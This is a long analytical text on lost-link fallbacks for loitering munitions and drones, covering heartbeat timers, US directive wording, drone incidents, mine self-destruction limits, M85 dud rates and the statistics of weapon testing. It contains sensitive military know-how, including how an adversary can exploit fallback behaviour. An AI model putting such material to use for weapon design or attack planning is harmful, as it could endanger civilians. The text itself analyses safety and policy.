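When no orders arrive, a receiver has no way to distinguish a broken link from an operator who has nothing to send. The control station therefore transmits a short signal at regular intervals, which engineers call a heartbeat. The weapon's software can then follow a fixed sequence:

1. It records when each valid heartbeat arrives and counts the seconds since the last one.
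2. If the count reaches a set limit, it declares the link lost.
3. It starts the fallback that the crew or designers stored for that part of the mission.
4. It keeps listening, and applies another stored rule if heartbeats return.

The heartbeat has to come from the operator's own station. If a relay satellite generates it, the weapon will keep receiving heartbeats after the station has lost contact with the satellite. A link can also fail in only one direction. If the weapon's video stops reaching the station but heartbeats still reach the weapon, the operator sees nothing and the weapon carries on as if supervised. To prevent this, the station can stop sending heartbeats whenever it has received nothing from the weapon for a set time.

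The rule for renewed contact matters most when the link is unstable. A munition at the edge of radio range could alternate between searching and flying home every few seconds. Designers can avoid this by requiring several heartbeats in a row before the software treats the link as restored. If the station sends a heartbeat every five seconds and one in five is normally lost, receiving three in a row takes about 24 seconds on average, and receiving ten in a row takes about three and a half minutes.

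When the link returns, the weapon should stay in its fallback until the operator has looked at the current situation and told it to resume the attack. It should also reject orders with old time stamps, because an order that the operator sent at minute 11 might arrive at minute 35 from a backlog in the network.

### How long to wait

If the weapon reacts to a lost signal after only a short wait, it abandons missions because of brief gaps in reception, but a longer wait leaves it unsupervised for longer.

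With the same heartbeat and a 20 percent chance of losing each one, the chance that six given heartbeats in a row are all lost is 0.2^6, or about 0.006 percent. But the station sends 720 heartbeats an hour, so a run of six losses at some point in that hour is much more likely. The table assumes that losses are independent and that the munition flies at 120 km/h.

| Wait before declaring the link lost | Chance of a false alarm in an hour | Distance flown before reacting |
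|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 99% | 0.5 km |
| 20 seconds | 60% | 0.7 km |
| 30 seconds | 4% | 1 km |
| 60 seconds | Less than 0.001% | 2 km |

The crew should base the wait on the longest gap in communication they normally expect, not on the average loss rate, because losses come in clusters. For example, if the munition's route takes it behind a hill for 45 seconds twice an hour, a 30-second wait will cause two false alarms an hour.

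How long the software should wait before reacting also depends on what the munition does next. A false alarm does little harm if the munition only circles for a minute, but it wastes the weapon if the munition permanently disables its warhead. The software can therefore react in two stages. After 15 seconds without contact, the munition starts no new attacks, and after 60 seconds it leaves the area. On the assumptions above, the first stage would begin between four and five times an hour on a healthy link, but each pause would last only about six seconds, so the munition would lose about half a minute of attack time an hour. It would rarely leave the area without good reason.

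Under steady jamming, a munition following the two-stage rule cannot attack, which is also the drawback of an expiring permission. A commander who wants it to attack anyway has to choose a different fallback.

### Where each fallback can cause harm

| Fallback | When it works well | Harm it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a set point | The weapon can land, and the route back is clear | An armed weapon crosses friendly troops or civilian air traffic |
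| Wait in place | The interruption is short | The weapon becomes an obstacle, or runs out of fuel over people |
| Continue to an approved target | The target cannot move and the approval is recent | The attack hits people who arrived after the approval |
| Continue searching | Few civilians can enter the area | The weapon attacks a target that no person has seen |
| Disarm | The weapon will come down where few people are | The wreck hits someone, or the enemy captures the weapon |

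Returning requires navigation. If jamming has also blocked the satellite signals the munition uses to find its position, it may miss the recovery point or fly over a village its route was meant to avoid. Many loitering munitions cannot land, so returning only changes where they come down.

Waiting for the link to return postpones the decision about what to do without it. A munition that circles while it waits will eventually run low on fuel, so its designers need a second fallback. A boat can wait much longer because it floats, but a stationary boat in a shipping lane is a hazard to other vessels.

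The same fallback setting, continuing to an approved target, could apply in very different situations. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the data connection, according to Just Security. Their operators still flew them most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive, so the approval was only seconds old when the weapon hit. In the tank formation case described earlier, the approval is 20 minutes old, and the formation the operator selected no longer exists.

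Continuing to search is the only fallback in the table under which the weapon can select new targets. The commander approved a type of target, an area and a time, so an attack on a new target may be within the approval. But if the approval assumed that an operator would be watching, as it did for the munition in the example, this fallback lets the weapon attack without that safeguard.

Disarming protects people from the warhead but not from a falling aircraft. It also abandons the mission, and an enemy may recover the weapon and study it. Some designers add self-destruction to prevent that recovery, but this creates other dangers.

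These fallbacks can harm different people. Returning and waiting mostly endanger people beneath the weapon, including those on its own side. Continuing endangers people near the target. Disarming usually hurts mainly the force that launched the weapon, because it loses the weapon and the target survives. A commander who compares fallbacks only by how many missions they save will therefore tend to prefer those that put other people at risk.

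### Fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-deadly

Engineers classify systems by what happens after a fault. A fail-safe system goes to a state in which it can do less harm. A railway signal that turns red when its circuit breaks is fail-safe, because trains stop. A fail-operational system keeps working, usually by using spare components. Some airliners are designed to complete an automatic landing after one part of the landing system fails, because losing the system just above the runway would be more dangerous than continuing.

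In a fail-deadly system, a fault leads to an attack. The term comes from nuclear deterrence, where a country may want an enemy to believe that it would retaliate even if its leadership were destroyed. The best-known example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system. By most accounts, it could pass on launch authority if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had ceased, but a small crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

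Returning, waiting and disarming are attempts at fail-safe behaviour. Continuing to an approved target or continuing to search is fail-operational behaviour, because the weapon keeps doing what it was already doing.

The munition in the example is not fail-deadly, because it would attack the radar at minute 42 even with a working link, unless the operator objected. A drone would be fail-deadly if it normally needed an operator to select each target but its software started selecting targets when the link failed. Losing contact would then give the drone an authority to attack that it did not have before, even if its designers thought they were only keeping the mission going.

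The labels also depend on whose safety is at stake. A ship's defensive gun that stops firing whenever its link fails is safe for a passing airliner but not for the ship's crew when a missile is approaching.

### Over a city, and seconds from impact

No fallback is safe everywhere. If an armed aircraft loses its link above a city and waits for the link to return, it circles over hundreds of thousands of people until its fuel runs low. If it disarms and comes down at once, several tonnes of metal and fuel land in a street. Flying to an empty area outside the city is probably the least harmful choice, if the aircraft's navigation works and the crew chose a suitable area before take-off.

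If a missile travelling at 300 m/s loses its link five seconds before impact, it is 1.5 km from the target, and a timer set to 30 seconds will not expire before it hits. A shorter timer would not necessarily help. Turning as hard as it could, at five times the acceleration of gravity, the missile would end up roughly 600 m to one side of its original path, or about 100 m if it had only two seconds left. At sea, it would probably hit water. In a town, it would hit a building that nobody had assessed, whereas the operator had at least examined the original target.

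Continuing to the approved target is a reasonable fallback for the missile but could be the worst one for the aircraft over the city. A single weapon may also need different fallbacks at different stages of flight. The munition could safely turn away early in its flight, but near the end of its dive, continuing to the target may be more reasonable. Crews therefore have to set fallbacks by location and stage of flight, which means more settings to get wrong and more combinations to test.

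Designers need to take particular care in setting the point after which the weapon no longer turns away. If they set it too early, the weapon may continue an attack that it could still have safely abandoned, and if they set it too late, the weapon may swerve into something nobody examined.

### The American rule on lost communications

A 2012 Department of Defense directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule allowed a drone to finish an attack on a selected target but not to choose another itself. A 2017 amendment to the directive left the rule unchanged.

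The 2023 directive omits the sentence. The paragraph that contained it now only exempts semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous operation from senior review. Neither Scharre's (2023) clause-by-clause commentary on the new text, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, nor Human Rights Watch's (2023) detailed comparison of the two versions mentions the deletion.

Much of the rule still applies indirectly, because the Department of Defense continues to define a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone designed to select its own targets after losing its link therefore has an autonomous mode, and it must go through the senior review that most new autonomous weapons need, unless one of the directive's exemptions applies.

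The old rule arguably allowed exceptions too. The 2012 directive required senior officials to review weapons intended for uses outside its standard categories, which included the lost-communications rule, so they might have been able to approve a weapon that broke it. There is no sign that this happened in the rule's early years. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review.

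So the deletion probably changed less than it first appears to. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, called the new directive "not a major policy change", though he was speaking about the directive as a whole rather than this deletion.

Still, the old rule required designers to plan for a lost link. The present definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is *intended* to do. If a badly designed drone starts attacking unselected targets when its link fails, it may still count as semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to do so. The directive's general testing requirements should catch such a fault, but testers no longer have a specific lost-link rule to check the drone against.

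Another change in wording makes the directive stricter. The 2012 text required a weapon that could not complete an engagement in the intended time to end it or "seek" further input from an operator before continuing. In 2023 the department replaced "seek" with "obtain". A weapon out of communication can seek input by transmitting a request that nobody receives, but it cannot obtain input until the link is restored.

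### What the rule leaves open for autonomous weapons

The 2012 rule never applied to autonomous weapons, and the 2023 directive does not specify what they must do when the link is lost. It requires a weapon to end an engagement only if the weapon cannot stay within the limits on time and area, or within other relevant constraints that match what its commander and operator intend. At minute 42 the munition is inside its square with 18 minutes left, so losing the link does not by itself require it to stop.

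A commander can close this gap by writing orders that make live supervision a condition of the mission. The working link then becomes one of the operational constraints, and a weapon that loses the link can no longer complete the engagement as intended. The directive allows this reading but does not require anyone to write such orders.

The definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators can end engagements in time even after a weapon failure, and the department counts jamming as a cause of failure. Under a literal reading, a weapon that operators can reach only over a single radio link might not qualify, because a common failure would leave them unable to intervene. A fallback that stops attacks when the link fails could arguably meet the requirement, since it would prevent the damage even though no operator could act, but the directive does not say whether that is enough.

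This has mattered more since the directive changed in 2023. The old version exempted some supervised defensive weapons from senior review if they protected bases or vehicles with people in them. As Scharre explains, people there could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new version also exempts supervised weapons that attack equipment in defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A defensive gun on an uncrewed boat can therefore be exempt from senior review, although nobody is on board to switch it off if the link fails.

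Such weapons may become more common. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. That monitoring also stops when the link is lost. The overdue rewrite of the directive could restore a rule on lost communications and extend it to autonomous weapons.

### When the fallback did not work

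Uncrewed aircraft have had lost-link procedures for decades, but these have failed in several incidents. On 2 August 2010, a US Navy crew in Maryland lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a robotic helicopter, during a test flight. The helicopter was supposed to return to its airfield but instead flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The crew regained control after roughly half an hour and landed it safely. The Navy blamed a software fault.

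In this case, the link and the fallback failed on the same flight. If a crew loses its link on one flight in 100 and the fallback fails one time in 100, both should fail on one flight in 10,000, provided the two failures are unrelated. But if the same software handles the radio and the return route, a single fault may affect both.

The US Army lost contact with an RQ-7 Shadow surveillance drone in southern Arizona at the end of January 2017. The Army assumed that it had crashed nearby and searched around its last known position. More than a week later, a hiker found it in a tree west of Denver, about 1,000 km from where it had taken off. A map of everywhere the drone could have flown on its fuel would have included that part of Colorado.

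In September 2009, the crew of an MQ-9 Reaper lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it flew on towards the country's northern border. The US Air Force sent a fighter to shoot it down before it could leave Afghan airspace, and the Reaper came down on a remote mountainside. The Air Force could still intervene because it knew where the Reaper was and had a fighter within reach. Neither would be likely for a small munition in the middle of a battle.

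The cause of an incident can be hard to establish. A drone that has drifted off course can leave the same radar track as one sent deliberately, and states may have reasons to dispute the cause. On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, around 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Belarus said that drones had gone off course because of jamming, while the Polish government called the incursion deliberate.

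Stopping can also be dangerous at sea. During US Navy tests off California in the summer of 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled and another ran into it. This was not a clear case of a lost radio link, but a fallback that tells a boat to stop carries a similar risk, because other boats nearby have to detect the stopped boat and avoid it.

These cases cannot show how often lost-link procedures fail, because news reports rarely cover a drone that loses its link and lands where it should. The Fire Scout and the Shadow were also flying over the United States, where no enemy was trying to interfere with them.

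### When the enemy chooses the moment

An enemy who can cut the link can also choose when and where a weapon's fallback behaviour begins. If every munition flies home by the same route, the enemy can jam several and wait for them along the way, or follow one back to its crew. If they circle, they become easier to shoot down. If they keep searching for targets, they do so without the operator who might have noticed a decoy.

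In December 2011, Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, an American stealth drone, and said its electronic warfare specialists had brought it down. American officials blamed a malfunction. Public evidence has not settled which account is right. Any lost-link fallback that lands an aircraft gently also makes it more useful to whoever finds it.

American policy recognises the problem in general terms. The Department of Defense requires that weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 directive also warned of losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. Human Rights Watch criticised the department for deleting references to "control" in 2023, including one about unauthorised parties. The newer text refers elsewhere to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". That wording is more useful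 for fallbacks, because an enemy can trigger one without taking control of the weapon.

One reply is to vary the fallback. Suppose a crew has four safe return routes and assigns one at random to each munition before launch. An enemy who can watch only one route will then intercept at most a quarter of the returning munitions on average, instead of all of them. Because the crew records each choice, it can still tell its own air defences where to expect the munitions. If the software picked the route at random in flight, the crew would not know which one it had picked and, with the link lost, could not find out. Every option also has to be acceptable where the weapon is flying, so a route over a town should not be included just to add variety.

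Separate navigation checks guard against interference that affects the weapon's position estimate as well as its link. The weapon can compare its satellite position with an estimate from its own motion sensors, or with landmarks that its camera detects. If the two disagree by more than the expected error, it should stop relying on either for an attack. Under the earlier assumptions about wind, the motion-sensor estimate is typically off by about 550 m after 30 minutes without correction. The crew would have to allow a disagreement of perhaps 1.5 km to avoid constant false alarms, so the check would catch only larger errors. It also becomes less sensitive the longer the weapon flies without a correction.

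The simplest response to jamming is to accept the lost mission. If a jammed munition disarms over an empty field, the enemy keeps its radar and nobody nearby dies. An enemy could also jam remotely piloted drones, so the force is no worse off than it was with those. A harmless fallback is also the hardest to exploit, because triggering it only stops the attack.

Armed forces will not always accept losing the mission when the link is lost. The directive states that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives, and does not mean "never engaging targets". A weapon that gives up when jammed loses the main advantage armed forces want from autonomy, and if it is protecting a ship, the crew may die as a result.

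For a munition searching land where civilians may be present, however, the case for accepting the loss is strong, because the commander can launch another munition once the link works again but cannot undo an attack on the wrong target. The case for continuing is stronger for a weapon defending a crewed ship against missiles in an empty area of sea. In both cases, commanders should assume that the enemy will cut the link at the worst possible moment, and should choose a fallback they could still justify if that happened.

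## Self-destruction and self-deactivation

A weapon designed to disarm or fly home when it loses its link depends on software that detects the loss and on parts that respond. If either fails, the weapon may stay dangerous for as long as it has power, or longer. Navies faced this problem before drones existed, because a drifting mine can sink a ship long after the vessel that laid it has left.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

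Hague Convention VIII (1907) regulates underwater mines that explode on contact. Article 1, in the U.S. State Department's published text, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour "after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

The hour begins when control ends, which may be later than when the crew lays the mine. If the same rule applied to the munition in the example, which lost its link at minute 12, the munition could stay dangerous until minute 72, 12 minutes past the commander's limit. The convention does not define when control ends, but for a mine that drifts away by itself, control could end at the moment of release. The torpedo rule avoids this question because it applies once the torpedo misses, rather than after a set time.

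The convention also has large exceptions. While anchored mines stay in place, states must only "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. If nobody is watching the mines any longer, the state that laid them must announce the danger zone, but only as soon as military needs allow. States that did not yet own suitable mines had to convert their old ones as soon as possible, with no deadline.

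Article 7 is the largest exception. The convention applies only if every state fighting in the war has joined it, so if one has not, the convention binds none of them. Argentina, Bolivia and Chile signed in 1907, but Overheid.nl's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, the Dutch government's list of parties, gives no ratification for them. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since. It also covers only contact mines, not modern mines that react to a ship's magnetism or sound. The study nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced customary law on sea mines.

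### Three ways to become harmless

The 1907 text does not specify how a mine should become harmless. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), which covers land mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, defines three mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Effect | What has to work | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | Destroys the munition | A trigger, such as a timer, and a detonator | Fragments |
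| Self-neutralisation | Makes the munition inoperable but leaves it intact | A trigger and a part that disables the munition | The explosive |
| Self-deactivation | Makes the munition inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, runs out for good | Nothing has to act, but the component must run out | The explosive |

Self-destruction is active and requires the mine's timer to count, its battery to supply current and its detonator to fire. Self-deactivation is a good back-up because it is passive, and the battery runs down whether or not anything else in the mine works. If self-destruction fails because the battery died early, the dead battery has already disabled the mine.

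A dead battery disables a mine only if the mine cannot explode without it. The protocol therefore bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when somebody tampers with it, can keep working after the rest of the mine has stopped. The loss of power also has to be irreversible, because a battery that is too cold to deliver enough current may recover when it warms up.

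A passive mechanism is a poor substitute for an active one because it is slow and its timing is hard to predict, but it can limit the effects of a software fault. In the earlier case, a computer restart kept the munition searching until minute 90. A battery that lasted only 70 minutes would have ended the search at minute 70, whatever the software did. The warhead might still explode when the munition came down, because a fuze can have its own power source.

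### The limits for scattered mines

The protocol sets failure limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery, rockets or aircraft. At most 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that at most one in 1,000 activated mines still functions as a mine after 120 days.

Both limits cover only "activated" mines, so a mine that never armed does not count towards either, although it still contains explosive. The limits apply to how manufacturers design and build the mines, and do not require anyone to check a particular minefield on day 120.

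Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard unless they are inside a marked, fenced and monitored area. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no figures for them. States could postpone the limits for older mines by up to nine years after the protocol came into force. Belarus cited this clause in a 2004 declaration, according to Overheid.nl. The United Nations' official status record, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, lists 106 parties and gives 3 December 1998 as the starting date, so the last postponements should have ended by December 2007.

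These limits do not apply to a loitering munition, because the protocol defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground or another surface. The text on autonomous weapons under negotiation in Geneva has a clause on deactivation.

### Why the two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

The limits of 10 percent and one in 1,000 seem to imply that the back-up may fail 1 percent of the time, since 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. The full formula is

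P(both fail) = P(self-destruction fails) × P(back-up fails, given that self-destruction has failed).

The second factor is the back-up's failure rate among the 1,000 mines that did not self-destruct. This equals its failure rate among all 10,000 mines only if the two failures are independent.

Suppose that 50 of those 1,000 mines have a timer circuit that never started. It did not fire the charge, and because it drew no current, the battery will outlast the 120 days. If the back-up fails in 1 percent of the other 950, the number of working mines after 120 days is

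50 + 0.01 × 950 ≈ 60,

six times the limit. A manufacturer that tested the batteries separately, in mines with working timers, would have predicted 10.

A self-destruct mechanism can fail along with the main fuze if they share a part, as happened in the M85, an Israeli bomblet that artillery shells scatter by the dozen. The M85 has a fuze that should explode it on impact and a slow-burning delay that should explode it some seconds later if the fuze does not. King, Dullum and Østern point out in *M85* (2007) that both depend on the bomblet arming fully and use the same detonator. They count at least 20 things that can go wrong before either mechanism can work. If arming fails in 8 percent of bomblets, at least 8 percent will be duds, however reliable the delay is.

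### Test results and field clearance

Many states that stocked the M85 claimed that less than 1 percent of the bomblets failed, and British commanders assumed 0.74 percent when they used it in Iraq in 2003. A Norwegian disposal expert who worked there usually found two or three duds per shell, and sometimes four, which is roughly 4 to 8 percent of the 49 bomblets in each shell.

King and colleagues calculated failure rates of 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 percent for the M85 at the three sites with enough evidence in southern Lebanon, where Israel used it in 2006. Including shells that did not open properly would have raised these rates. However, the survey could cover only places where somebody had reported duds, and the 12.2 percent comes from six duds among 49 bomblets. At another site, a clearance organisation estimated 1.5 to 3 percent after a brief visit, although it expected a full search to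 find more duds. The true average in Lebanon may therefore be below 10 percent, but it is very unlikely to be below 1 percent.

Testing on hard ground explains part of the gap, because the impact fuze works well there and the back-up self-destruct mechanism is rarely needed. If the fuze explodes 980 of 1,000 test bomblets, only 20 are left to test the back-up. Temperature can matter too. *Operation Desert Storm*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), gives a 23 percent dud rate for bomblets from rockets that testers had cooled to −25°F (about −32°C).

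The M85 still failed less often than older American bomblets without a self-destruct mechanism. Norwegian People's Aid estimates in *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* that at least 20 percent of those older bomblets fail. King and colleagues could not determine how much of the difference came from the self-destruct mechanism and how much from newer, better-made parts. They also warn that M85 duds are harder to clear because they can go off in two ways.

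The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions made no exception for bomblets with self-destruct mechanisms. After Lithuania withdrew from the treaty, Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* (2025) argued that no newer bomblet changes the findings on the M85. Norwegian People's Aid campaigns for the ban, but one of the M85 study's three authors was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment.

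American scatterable mines are closer to the design in the protocol, because they self-destruct and also have a battery that runs out. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), the Department of Defense claimed that self-destruction worked in 99.99 percent of these mines and battery exhaustion in more than 99.999 percent. Multiplying the two failure rates would give about one live mine in a billion. Tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years also left no live mines.

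The US Army's own 1998 field manual gives the share of these mines that fail to self-destruct as intended as 2 to 5 percent, at least 200 times the claimed rate of 0.01 percent. American forces used about 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War. The claimed rate would have left about 12 duds, but a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported 1,977 duds there.

The Department of Defense disputed the contractor's data. It said the contractor had misidentified some ordnance and had reported 746 duds of one anti-vehicle mine, although American forces had fired only 432 of them. That is a serious error, but excluding all 746 still leaves 1,231 duds, about 100 times the expected number. Some experts suggested that American forces had used many more mines than they recorded. But at the claimed failure rate, it would take more than 12 million mines to produce 1,231 duds, and American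 forces took only about 2.2 million to the region.

The Kuwait figures are evidence against the claim about self-destruction, but not necessarily against the claim about batteries, because the contractor's teams may have found mines whose batteries were already dead. Some of the contractor's former employees told GAO they thought mines had exploded with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, possibly because of the heat. If they were right, a dead battery does not always make a mine safe to approach. American disposal teams also allow for late explosions. They normally wait 22 days before destroying duds of one air-dropped type that has a maximum setting of 15 days.

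### Rockets that end their own flight

Space launches use a more sophisticated form of self-destruction. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground tracks the rocket and sends a destruct command if it goes off course. An autonomous flight termination system makes that decision on board, in four steps:

1. Before launch, engineers load the boundaries that debris must not cross, along with the rules for ending the flight.
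2. During the flight, the system calculates the rocket's position and speed from satellite signals and motion sensors, and predicts where the debris would land if the flight ended at that moment.
3. If the prediction breaks a rule, the system shuts down the engines or destroys the rocket without waiting for a command.
4. If the navigation data stop, the system starts a timer and ends the flight before the rocket could have become a danger outside the boundaries.

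For example, if the predicted impact point is 60 km inside the boundary and can move towards the boundary at no more than 4 km per second, the timer must run for less than 15 seconds. Engineers also keep the termination system separate from the rocket's main flight computer, so that a fault that sends the rocket off course does not also disable the termination system.

SpaceX first relied on such a system for an operational launch in February 2017. Three months later, safety officials in New Zealand ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket after losing its data. Rocket Lab said that the rocket had been flying normally and that a contractor had set up ground equipment incorrectly. An onboard system would not have depended on that equipment.

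Onboard termination can fail as well. During the first full Starship test flight in April 2023, the system issued a destruct command and the charges fired, according to SpaceX, but the rocket did not break up immediately. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said the delay was about 40 seconds.

A launch range is a much easier setting than a battlefield. Its staff can clear ships and aircraft from the danger area and postpone the launch if a boat sails in. They know the planned route, so a large departure from it is a clear sign of failure. A loitering munition has no such route, because its task is to go wherever it detects a target. The range also has no enemy trying to jam the satellite signals. If the system destroys a healthy rocket by mistake, the owner loses money but the debris falls into an empty sea, whereas mistakenly destroying a munition over a town could kill people.

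The rules for a rocket also need only position, speed and time. A similar system could destroy a munition that left its 10 km square, if the navigation worked, but it could not detect that an attack inside the square had become wrong.

### Attacks before the deadline

An end date makes a large difference to people who live in the area afterwards. In 2002, 11 years after the Gulf War, Kuwait was still finding and destroying about 200 cluster munition duds a month, according to Human Rights Watch (2003). If 10,000 mines had no self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, and nobody removed them or set them off, all of them would still be live years later. Under the protocol's limits, no more than 10 would still work after 120 days.

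But most of the remaining danger comes from mines that work as intended. If every mine stays live for the full 30 days, the 10,000 mines account for 300,000 mine-days. Even if all 1,000 permitted failures then stay live until day 120, they add only 90,000. During the first month, a farmer can set off a mine as easily as a soldier can, and neither mechanism changes this. Mines also self-destruct regardless of who is nearby. American mines with a four-hour setting start exploding after 3 hours and 12 minutes, so someone who relies on the full four hours could be walking among them.

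A shorter setting reduces this danger but also gives the force less time to achieve its purpose. In the example, even a perfectly reliable self-destruct timer set for minute 60 would not protect the friendly troops who had captured the radar, because the munition would reach them at minute 42.

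## Evidence that the weapon will behave as intended

The dud counts in Kuwait and Lebanon suggest that self-destructing mines and bomblets failed far more often than armies had claimed. Their self-destruct mechanisms only had to go off on time, whereas a loitering munition has to navigate, recognise a radar and stay within its limits, and nobody can correct it once the link is down. A commander therefore needs good reasons before launch to believe that it will do all of this.

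### Assurance, reliability, legality and trust

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the weapon will behave as intended in stated conditions. Reliability is narrower, because it measures only how often a weapon performs its function. In May 1999 the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a nearby Yugoslav supply warehouse, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay in Technology and Society by Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, attributes the mistake to faulty maps and a review process that missed the error. The satellite-guided weapon was reliable, since it went to the coordinates people had given it, but assurance would also have had to cover how those coordinates were produced.

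Before the Department of Defense acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon, it requires a legal review, in which lawyers decide whether the weapon is consistent with the law. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes a separate American safety review that covers storage, handling, transport and use. Lawyers may approve a weapon assuming that it works as its makers describe, but their approval is not evidence that it does. Trust is not evidence either, because it is a person's attitude and can be higher or lower than the evidence warrants.

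Hall also distinguishes verification, which shows that software meets its requirements, from validation, which shows that it operates as intended. If the munition's written requirement is to attack any signal that matches a profile, software that attacks a civilian weather radar with a matching signal passes verification but fails validation, because no commander intended that attack.

### Why silence raises the burden of proof

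Suppose the munition would attack something it shouldn't in 2 percent of missions if nobody intervened, and a supervisor with a working link stops 90 percent of those attacks. Then 0.2 percent of supervised missions end in a wrong attack, compared with 2 percent of missions without contact. To be as safe without contact as it is under supervision, the munition would have to make wrong attacks one-tenth as often.

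If a supervisor catches only half of a munition's errors, the munition only has to halve its error rate to be as reliable without supervision. People also misidentify targets, so an army would have to measure how well its supervisors perform before it could say how much extra evidence it needs for a munition that operates out of communication.

Engineers should also score tests differently when the weapon will operate out of communication. A safety officer on a test range can usually stop a flight. If the officer stops the munition from diving at the wrong transmitter, that flight has to count as a failure, because nobody could have stopped the munition without a link. Otherwise a record of 300 flights with no wrong attacks could include 20 in which a person prevented one.

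The Department of Defense requires testing to a standard that matches the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. It also makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but its directive gives no figures for them. One of its AI principles calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. When the communications link is down, only an onboard mechanism can disengage or deactivate the weapon.

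### What 300 clean flights can support

Suppose the munition has an unknown probability p of failing on any one mission. If missions are independent of each other, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)^n. After a run of n successes, engineers can calculate how high p would have to be for such a run to be unlikely. With the usual threshold of 5 percent,

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

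If a munition completes n flights without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 flights without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1 percent. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 flights would be less than 5 percent.

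| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 10 | About 30 | About 46 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

A test range that flies 20 missions every working day could finish 300 in three weeks, but 30,000 would take about six years. A failure rate "below 1 percent" is a weak claim for a force that uses many munitions. If the force launches 1,000, a rate just under 1 percent would mean almost ten wrong attacks.

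The number of trials needed also depends on what counts as a trial. In the earlier example, the square contained 20 civilian transmitters. To keep the chance of a false match below 1 percent for the whole mission, the munition must falsely match no more than about one transmitter in 2,000. Showing this takes about 6,000 encounters without a false match, for example 300 flights past 20 transmitters each.

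Simulation is much cheaper than real flights. A computer might simulate 30,000 missions overnight, and the Pentagon directive calls for testers to use modelling and simulation whenever feasible when they check changed software. But the results apply to the real munition only if the simulated radars, weather and terrain behave like real ones, and testers need real flights to establish that.

### When the tests differ from the war

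The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and representative of actual use, and weapon tests can easily fail both assumptions. Suppose the 300 flights took place at ten sites, 30 at each, and the conditions at a site decide whether the munition works there. Then 30 flights at one site provide no more information than one flight, so the engineers have only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 percent rather than 1 percent.

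Conditions that nobody tested are a bigger problem. If the trials cover the conditions of 90 percent of real missions, with a failure rate of 1 percent, and the munition fails in 20 percent of the rest, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.9 percent.

The flights say nothing about the 20 percent. It could just as well be 2 or 80.

Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, points out that companies did most of their testing of self-driving cars in sunny California and Arizona, while the cars had trouble with events such as broken traffic lights. He expects a larger gap between peacetime tests and war. Driverless taxis have since become a commercial service in several American cities, so his general scepticism about the cars looks dated. But the taxi companies expanded one city at a time, and an army cannot expect to do the same in a war.

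An enemy can also look for the conditions in which the weapon fails. Suppose the munition fails in one of every 1,000 situations on the test range. If the enemy discovers that situation and can recreate it in half of all missions, the failure rate rises to about 50 percent. The test result was correct, but it was an average over situations that no enemy had chosen. American policy requires realistic tests that include possible adversary actions, and testers can have a team play the enemy, but such tests only show how the weapon copes with that team's ideas. In 2017, Hall considered it increasingly difficult for operators to predict how a system would perform against an adaptive adversary.

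Software updates also weaken the evidence, because the clean flights were made with the old version. The directive requires new tests after a change to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that this includes changes from machine learning. If a munition kept learning in flight, the software that attacked at minute 42 would differ from the version engineers had tested.

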